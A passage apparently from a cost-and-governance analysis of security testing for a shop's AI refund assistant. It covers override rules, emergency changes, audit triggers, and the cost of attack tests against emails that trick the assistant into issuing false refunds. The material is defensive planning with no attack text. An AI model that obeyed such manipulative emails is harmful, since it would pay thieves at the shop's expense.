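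The head of customer service is a sensible person to override an ordinary failure, because they are responsible for both delayed customers and false refunds. If the head wrote the edit, the owner should decide. A decision about a new model involves a larger trade-off between business needs and security. DORA suggests that senior people make trade-offs of that kind rather than approve every change.

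Nobody should be able to override a failure on the "never" list. If the new version reveals a customer's address, the team can still release the edit by first removing the assistant's access to addresses.

Staff can remove a permission in an emergency without waiting for a test, but an emergency edit to the prompt has to go through the quick gate. In the FCA's data, 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly less than the rate for all changes. The FCA suggests that staff may have been more careful with emergency changes, but also that a new problem might not have been counted separately because an incident was often already open.

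The yearly audit should come early if any of these things happens:

- The shop moves to a different provider, or gives the assistant a tool that can spend more money or read more personal data.
- A real attack succeeds that neither the gate nor the weekly search had found.
- The team discovers a live version with no matching test result.
- The gate catches fewer than half of the faults that the team plants.
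- Overrides and emergency changes exceed one in ten releases over three months.

The last figure is a judgement based on the FCA's review, in which emergency changes made up 3 to 5% of all changes but almost 20% at some firms. At 20%, the emergency exception is becoming the normal process. An early audit can be narrow. If the shop adds a tool, the testers may need only two days to test it.

The cost depends mostly on the price of each run. Bhardwaj's short trials cost about 0.29 cents each, but a worked example for a customer support agent assumes 15 cents, or $750 for a check of 50 scenarios with 100 runs apiece. The table uses prices of half a cent and 15 cents. The lower price is above Bhardwaj's figure because the refund assistant has a longer prompt than the agents in those trials.

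| Test | Runs a year | At half a cent | At 15 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick gate, 100 edits | 80,000 | $400 | $12,000 |
| Full suite every night | 3,467,500 | $17,300 | $520,000 |
| Weekly search | 156,000 | $800 | $23,400 |
| Four new models | 100,000 | $500 | $15,000 |
| Total | 3,803,500 | $19,000 | $570,000 |

The attacking model's own messages would cost extra. The nightly suite accounts for more than 90% of the runs, although the assistant changes only twice a week. At the higher price, the shop should run the full suite weekly with two repeats of each test, and only 100 runs every night. This would cut the total for all tests to about $71,000, or $2,400 at the lower price. The 1,900 weekly runs would still narrow the interval around a 2% success rate to about 1.5–2.7%, which is enough to check the shop's 3% limit. However, some weaknesses would stay live for up to six days longer.

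Bhardwaj's example cuts the cost of a check from $750 to $11.10, partly by using stored records and partly by running most of the remaining trials on a cheaper model. The cheaper model is a poor substitute in a security test because different models have different weak points.

To estimate the cost of labour, suppose the outside firm spends 15 days on the attack, the examination of the gate and the retest, at $1,500 a day, and the shop's staff spend 300 hours a year writing tests and reading results, at $50 an hour. At these assumed rates, labour adds $37,500, so with the reduced nightly tests the whole schedule costs roughly $40,000 to $110,000 a year.

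For the shop described, that is too much to spend on preventing false refunds alone. At one attack a day and a £50 limit, thieves would take £18,250 a year even if every attack succeeded. A regression that raised the attack success rate from 2% to 5% would cost the shop an extra £45 a month, so cutting the time it stays live from 9 months to 3.6 would save only £243. With 100 attacks a day, the same cut would save £24,300 per regression.

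The number of attacks can rise quickly once a thief finds an email that works, so the shop shouldn't rely on today's figure. But it should first pay for refund caps and for payment software that checks each claim against the order. It could then keep the quick gate and a weekly run of the suite, and ask the outside firm for three days instead of fifteen. The rest of the schedule becomes worth buying when attacks are more frequent, or when the assistant can give away something worth more than a £50 refund.
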